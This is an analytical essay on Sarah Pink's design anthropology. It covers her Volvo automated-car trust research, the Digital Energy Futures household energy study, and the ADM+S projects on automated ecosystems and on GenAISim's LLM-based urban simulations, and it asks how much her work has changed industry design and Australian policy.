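But the doubt that designers can produce trust seems overstated to me. Airline passengers board planes they don't understand, largely because planes rarely crash and regulators investigate when they do. Their trust also depends on circumstances, but good engineering created many of those circumstances. Pink's argument works better against a company that hopes a friendly voice will win people over than against one that builds a safer car and publishes its crash record.

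### Digital Energy Futures

Pink told the futures magazine Farsight that the energy research was a new phase of her work. The Digital Energy Futures project examined how digital technology would change life at home, and therefore how much electricity households would need and when they would need it. The Australian Research Council funded the project through its Linkage scheme, with Monash, the network companies Ausgrid and AusNet Services, and the advocacy body Energy Consumers Australia as partners.

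The researchers first reviewed what the industry expected of future homes. They then did research with 72 households in Victoria and New South Wales and added consumer survey data, according to Monash University's *New energy management foresights for electric vehicles and renewable energy*. A sample of 72 households is large for ethnography but small for estimating what millions of homes will do.

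Their 2021 report, *Future Home Life*, identified 45 trends in seven areas of home life, such as cooking and eating, or working and studying at home. Energy Consumers Australia (2021) acknowledged that some were fairly obvious, including the growth in electric cars and elaborate gaming rooms. The report's ten principles for forecasters, which Monash University's *The future home* summarises, are more valuable. One is that people's lives are becoming less secure and more changeable, so they won't stay in the customer segments that forecasters put them in.

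The report also treats care as a source of energy demand. A family that runs the air conditioner for an elderly parent with a heart condition may keep it on when electricity becomes expensive and cut back on something else, even though a forecaster might expect them to turn it off.

#### Charging an electric car at home

Electric cars show how this account differs from a standard forecast. Network companies want to avoid many cars charging at once in the early evening, when people are also cooking and running heaters or air conditioners. The usual solution is to make electricity cheaper later at night and assume drivers will wait.

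The researchers found that most people would like to charge their cars at home, in the garage. Pink told ADM+S in its 2022 podcast that people wanted to decide when charging started and stopped, and to have the car there if they needed it. They were thinking about being prepared as well as price. For example, a mother who gets home at six with a nearly empty battery might save a few dollars by waiting until midnight to charge, but she couldn't drive a sick child to hospital at nine.

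A company that understood this could offer to charge the car to a third immediately and do the rest overnight. That would still move most of the demand out of the evening and leave the mother enough charge for an emergency. The research could have practical uses like this, but the idea needs a trial with real cars and bills, and Pink gave no figure for "most".

Home charging also depends on having somewhere to park. A tenant who parks on the street can't use a cheap overnight rate, even if she is flexible about when she charges. Pink warned that the switch to electric cars will create new inequalities unless energy support and infrastructure serve different groups evenly, in both cities and rural areas.

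The final report used scenarios about three invented households. One family, the well-off Johnsons, own an electric car and were first drawn to it by its performance. In Monash University's *Energy transition at risk unless future needs of consumers are better understood*, Strengers says the scenarios are meant to "update and expand" those the industry already uses. Planners can use them to see what a forecast has left out, but not to estimate how many families live like the Johnsons.

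Later work provided some numbers. Three other Victorian network companies, CitiPower, Powercor and United Energy, took part in a follow-up study with 36 households and a survey with 1,325 responses. Monash University's *Future Home Demand report released* lists 51 trends and nine possible future peaks in demand among the study's results. In 2025 Monash researchers based another survey on the trends from both projects, and they plan to repeat it every year, according to Monash University's *Climate risks deepen energy hardships*. Repeating it should show which trends are growing and which were limited to the households in the original studies.

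### Independence, and whether the companies changed anything

Research with companies may end up serving the companies' aims. Volvo coordinated the trust project, and its employees helped write the AHA catalogue and the 2018 report, which states that its findings contributed to marketing and branding. Halmstad University's *A human approach to designing future cities and intelligent cars* (2018) lists Robert Broström of Volvo as an adjunct professor on the university's team. According to Halmstad University's *Everyday experiences in focus when developing digitalised cars of the future* (2022), Thomas Lindgren did his doctorate with Volvo "in order to develop future products and services".

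I see no sign that Volvo suppressed unwelcome results. The published work describes commuters who would sooner give up their cars than their phones, and residents who would rather walk. The title of Pink's 2018 keynote lecture, "Will my self-driving car kill me?", also raised a concern that a carmaker would be unlikely to advertise. Volvo is more likely to have influenced which questions the researchers asked. A carmaker wants to know how people come to trust its cars, whereas a road safety charity might ask when drivers should distrust them.

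Pink argues that anthropologists should take part in design as well as criticise it. She co-edited a 2022 book, *An Anthropology of Technologies and Futures*, on how they can do so. In describing the book, EASA's *Books and Multimodal work by the Future Anthropologies Network* acknowledges that the work creates "ethical challenges" as well as opportunities. Access is a good argument for taking part. Without Volvo, the researchers could not have ridden to work in the test cars, and without the network companies they would have had less chance of reaching the people who write the forecasts.

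But there is little evidence that the research has changed design from inside, as promised. Rydström and colleagues state that their findings have a "direct impact" on how Volvo will introduce automated driving, but they don't name a feature that Volvo added, altered or dropped. The trust project was supposed to produce guidelines and requirements for Volvo's product development. In its summary of the results, Vinnova mentions only that the team explored how to feed research into that process and concluded that cooperation, format and timing matter.

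The evidence from the energy project has the same gap. AusNet Services' *Final Digital Energy Futures report helps plan low carbon future* endorses the research by repeating Strengers's remarks about improving industry scenarios, but it doesn't give a revised forecast. Three more network companies joined the follow-up study, so the industry evidently found the research useful. Still, no specific change to a car, forecast, electricity price or network plan is publicly known to have come from either partnership. Companies often keep such decisions confidential, so there may have been changes that weren't made public. Volvo could settle the question by naming one control it redesigned after those drives to work, and AusNet could do so by publishing its charging forecasts from before and after the project.

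## Influence on Australian research and policy

Pink's approach could also have spread outside industry if researchers in other fields adopted it in joint projects, former colleagues took it to new jobs, other scholars used it, or governments acted on the findings. The evidence is clearest for joint projects.

Pink co-leads two of the ADM+S centre's 12 main projects, one on ecosystems and one on AI simulation. She is also an investigator on a third, about language and cultural diversity in the Asia-Pacific.

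### Automated systems and other species

The ecosystems project studies how automated decision-making affects animals and environments, and people's relationships with them. ADM+S's *ADM, Ecosystems and Multispecies Relationships* lists delivery drones, smart farming and smart garbage trucks as examples. Pink leads the project with Yolande Strengers, Deborah Lupton, Christine Parker and Michael Richardson. They plan to produce an Ecosystems Playbook, a toolkit for policymakers, industry and communities. They also want to change the debate about "safe and responsible AI".

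The federal government has used that phrase as the title of a consultation. Discussions of responsible AI usually concern harm to people, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and the project adds harm to other species. For example, a regulator might check that a delivery drone won't fall on anyone or film through their windows, but a drone that passes both checks could still scare birds off their nests.

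The Playbook is also meant to consider whether Australia should require environmental impact assessments for automated systems. This is the project's most concrete idea, but it would be hard to put into practice. The same drone might be harmless over a car park and harmful over a wetland, so assessing the software alone wouldn't be enough. Parker and fellow team member Fiona Haines have analysed how hard it is to measure AI's environmental impact. A new assessment scheme would also go against current policy because, according to ADM+S, the Australian government intends to rely on existing law to regulate AI.

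In 2025 the team published journal articles, books, book chapters and conference papers. It also interviewed artists about AI and the natural world, and held public focus groups about generative AI that covered what people know about the environmental effects of data centres. Mardi Reardon-Smith, a research fellow at Monash, did fieldwork on automated technology for managing feral cats. Her case is a good test of the project's ideas because protecting native animals often means killing cats, and adding other species to the definition of responsible AI doesn't settle which species should come first. Most of the publications from this fieldwork had not yet appeared by the end of 2025.

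Jeni Lee has also begun a documentary called *Entangled*. It follows a marine scientist's work with humpback whales and Watch on Nature, a platform the public uses to expose deforestation. The project looks at how automation might help the environment as well as harm it.

The researchers were still preparing the Playbook at the end of 2025. They had begun fieldwork, and a talk at a citizen science conference had led to formal interviews with conservationists. The researchers planned to interview more environmental organisations in 2026.

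### How GenAISim simulates people and cities

GenAISim uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to simulate people and cities for decision-makers. Its intended uses include transport, urban policy and health. Pink co-leads the project with five others, including the computer scientist Flora Salim and the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall. ADM+S's *GenAISim* lists 24 researchers, of whom only Pink and Debora Lanzeni are at Monash.

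A simulated person is called an agent. A researcher might give an agent an age, a job and an address, then ask a language model what this person would do if her bus came half as often. With thousands of agents, the researcher can simulate a suburb.

In *Using Large Language Model Agents for Generative, Data-Driven Simulations in Urban Planning*, Devin Yuncheng Hua, a research fellow at the University of New South Wales, describes the limits of earlier systems. One let agents with different profiles discuss a planning decision but couldn't simulate how they travelled. Another, OpenCity, simulated the daily movements of up to 10,000 agents in cities such as Sydney and Beijing, but the agents didn't talk to each other. A transport planner would want both abilities, because people often arrange lifts by talking to a neighbour.

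GenAISim's main tool, SOCIA, builds simulations from policy questions that users describe in ordinary language. It drafts a blueprint of the agents, how they interact, what the policymaker can change and which data to test the result against. With some help from a person, it then writes the code, compares the simulation with real observations and revises it.

*SOCIA* (2025) separates a simulation's structure (λ) from its adjustable numbers (ω). In the bus example, λ might include the rule that people choose between the bus, the car and staying at home, and ω might include how much they dislike waiting. SOCIA first keeps λ fixed and searches for values of ω that fit the data. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier runs to choose which values to try next, so it needs fewer runs. Simulation-based inference estimates how probable different values are instead of picking a single best one. If the results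 suggest that the structure is wrong, SOCIA changes λ, perhaps by letting agents get lifts from neighbours, and repeats the search.

Changing the structure is meant to prevent what the team calls "statistical mimicry", in which a simulation gets the right totals for the wrong reasons. For example, a simulation might reproduce today's bus use by assuming that people hate waiting, when they avoid the bus because the stop is dark. It would then wrongly predict that more buses would attract them.

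The team built its first prototype in 2025. Researchers who tried it at the centre's annual symposium asked for clearer records of the prompts and code changes, fewer technical dependencies and better visualisations. In July 2026, Hua, Weatherhead and colleagues presented a later version in their paper *SOCIA-EVO* (2026) at a leading computational linguistics conference. ADM+S (2026) announced in May that Hua had also won a 12-month UNSW fellowship to develop the tool commercially.

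*SOCIA-EVO* has five authors, and Pink is not one of them. Her role as co-leader shows that computer scientists and an anthropologist are working on the same project, but not that ethnography has influenced the software.

Another GenAISim result supports Pink's doubts about long-range forecasts. The team assembled more than two decades of traffic data from Los Angeles and New South Wales and found that most leading forecasting models struggled to predict traffic across long gaps in time. The paper won the best paper award at SIGSPATIAL 2025, a conference on spatial computing. Pink usually doubts forecasts because people improvise. The study adds evidence from traffic records, but these can't show how much of the error came from improvisation.

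### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Pink wants designers to start with real people, so GenAISim is an unexpected project for her to co-lead. Some researchers hope to use simulated people as research participants. *Position* (2025) calls the method promising and defines its aim as producing data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. The method is attractive because a planner could question thousands of agents in an afternoon and ask each about dozens of possible bus routes.

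Simulated answers can also sound realistic. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 qualitative researchers about using language models as participants. The researchers were sceptical at first, but were surprised that the models produced narratives similar to those in their own studies. Today's models are much better, so their stories are probably more convincing.

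But a convincing story may not be true of anyone in the suburb a planner is studying. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that current agents mostly turn demographic details into plausible behaviour without coherent reasoning behind it. This makes them unreliable for predicting how people will respond to a change, which is what a planner most needs to know.

GenAISim's researchers found a related problem. They gave agents explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which could steer the agents' behaviour, but the language models did not reliably keep them stable over time. For example, an agent might start the day wanting to save money and then take a taxi home for no reason. Ethnographers can ask real people to explain similar inconsistencies.

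The team has not claimed that agents can replace people in general. It planned a benchmark for 2026, GenAISim-Bench, to test whether simulations match real outcomes or only produce plausible narratives. It also planned to try a prototype on one or two real policy problems that year and write a paper on where decision-makers should and shouldn't use the method. Weatherall is separately studying the role of AI agents in policymaking.

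#### Pink's view of AI in futures research

Pink has written about a similar use of AI, though not about GenAISim itself. She asked how AI could help researchers understand how people will live in 2050, and three language models (Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) discussed her question with each other. In *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*, Pink (2025) calls the result "inspiring, uncanny, concerning and provocative".

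Her main criticism is that the models treated anthropology as a source of data for AI. For example, they proposed training AI on Indigenous knowledge, whereas she would prefer research led by Indigenous people. She also thinks they overlooked the limits of AI's ability to analyse ethnographic material and said too little about power when discussing conflicts. She thought they sounded like computer scientists and wondered whether this came from their training data or their makers. But she partly welcomed their optimism, and she thinks people and AI could collaborate on this kind of research.

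The organisers later asked the same models to respond to Pink, and told them to avoid merely agreeing and to develop counter-arguments. The models' disagreement is therefore not evidence that she was wrong. How Is AI Changing Science's *LLMs Respond to Sarah Pink’s Reflections on the LLM Discussion* (2025) reproduces the prompt.

#### Where ethnography and simulation fit together

Simulated people seem a poor substitute for residents at the start of a design project, when designers don't yet know what to ask. An agent might mention enjoying a chat with neighbours on the way to work, like the woman in the Swedish research, but designers would still have to ask residents to know whether this was true of anyone. Language models have also learned from a lot of writing about technology, so they might give planners another version of Pod Man.

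Ethnography could be more useful in deciding what goes into λ, the simulation's structure. SOCIA can adjust how much agents value their time, but this won't help if the reason people refuse a shuttle is missing from the simulation. If residents told researchers that they enjoy talking on the way to work, the researchers could add this to the structure and then estimate how many shuttle seats would stay empty. Pink's Laureate Fellowship team could try the same approach when it combines its qualitative models with forecasts.

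Researchers could also test this directly by giving agents the basic details of people in an unpublished study, then comparing the agents' answers with what those people said. The study would have to be unpublished because a language model might otherwise repeat findings from its training data. If the agents predicted what surprised the ethnographers, the argument for meeting people first would be much weaker.

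Some ethnographers use AI alongside real participants. *Speculating with Machines* (2026) describes a workshop set in 2050 in which people explored possible kinds of work with human and non-human collaborators. This avoids the problem of replacing participants with AI, because the participants can still object to what the AI suggests.

### Former colleagues and other researchers

Thao Phan led the Future Automated Mobilities project. She was a research fellow at the centre in May 2024, when *New ADM+S Project Film* (Campbell, 2024) described her work on automation in public space. By 2025 she was an affiliate contributing to the centre's projects on online advertising and on language and cultural diversity. Phan and Lee made the documentary *AI in the Street: Drone Observatory*, which won an award at the New Media Film Festival in Los Angeles and was a finalist for best ethnographic film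 at another festival.

Lee has also brought documentary work to other parts of the centre. She directed *I Am Not a Number* with the researcher Georgia van Toorn and activists from ROBONDIS, and it premiered on the streaming service SBS On Demand in 2025. These films are reasonable evidence that filmmaking has spread beyond Pink's own projects. But Lee is an experienced filmmaker and Phan an established researcher, so Pink isn't solely responsible for their later work. Festival awards also don't show that a film changed anyone's plans.

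Pink's textbook on visual ethnography has gone through several editions, which suggests that teachers and students still use it. But her methods began to influence academics well before she founded the lab, and that influence concerns how to do research more than her findings about transport or energy.

Researchers have also compared their own software with SOCIA. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) treats one version of SOCIA as the strongest competitor in its field. This is a sign of SOCIA's standing in computer science, but the paper compares methods of building simulators, which has little to do with anthropology.

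### Use by governments and regulators

The centre appears to have more influence on policy than Pink's own projects. ADM+S counted 50 briefings to government, industry and community groups in 2025. Its researchers also made submissions on subjects including copyright, automated decisions in government and women's pain. Pink is not a named author of any of these submissions, though one was from the centre as a whole, and she is not listed as giving any of the briefings. None of the listed briefings was for a transport or energy department.

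The ecosystems project reached an advocacy group. In December 2025 Lee and Bianca Vallentine, also of Monash, spoke at a Wilderness Society forum about Watch on Nature and *Entangled*. The society already used the platform, so the event was more publicity for its work than an example of research changing its policy.

The centre lists a European Union policy paper that cites work by M. Gomez-Hernandez on the requirements for inclusive automated vehicle services, a subject closer to Pink's transport research. The entry doesn't give the finding that the paper used, and the citation isn't evidence of influence on Australian policy.

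The centre also lists the federal government's interim response to the consultation on safe and responsible AI among the documents that cite its researchers. The cited work's author list gives six names followed by "et al.", so Pink may have contributed. Even if she did, a joint submission would be a poor guide to her own opinions. In her 2025 essay she asks how AI ethics might take account of the ethical choices people make in everyday life, but she takes no position on AI safety or regulation.

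The Australian Digital Inclusion Index, another of the centre's projects, has clearly influenced policy. It measures how well people can access, afford and use digital technology. More than two dozen reports and strategies, many of them from governments, cited it in 2025, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses it as an indicator.

A public servant can put an index's latest score straight into a report. The same person would be much less likely to cite a film about a blind commuter, even if it persuaded them to ask a different question. The 2025 lists could also miss earlier uses of Pink's main transport studies, which came out in 2022 and 2023. The lists are therefore weak evidence that her work has had no effect on policy, but they include no example of an Australian department changing a plan because of it.
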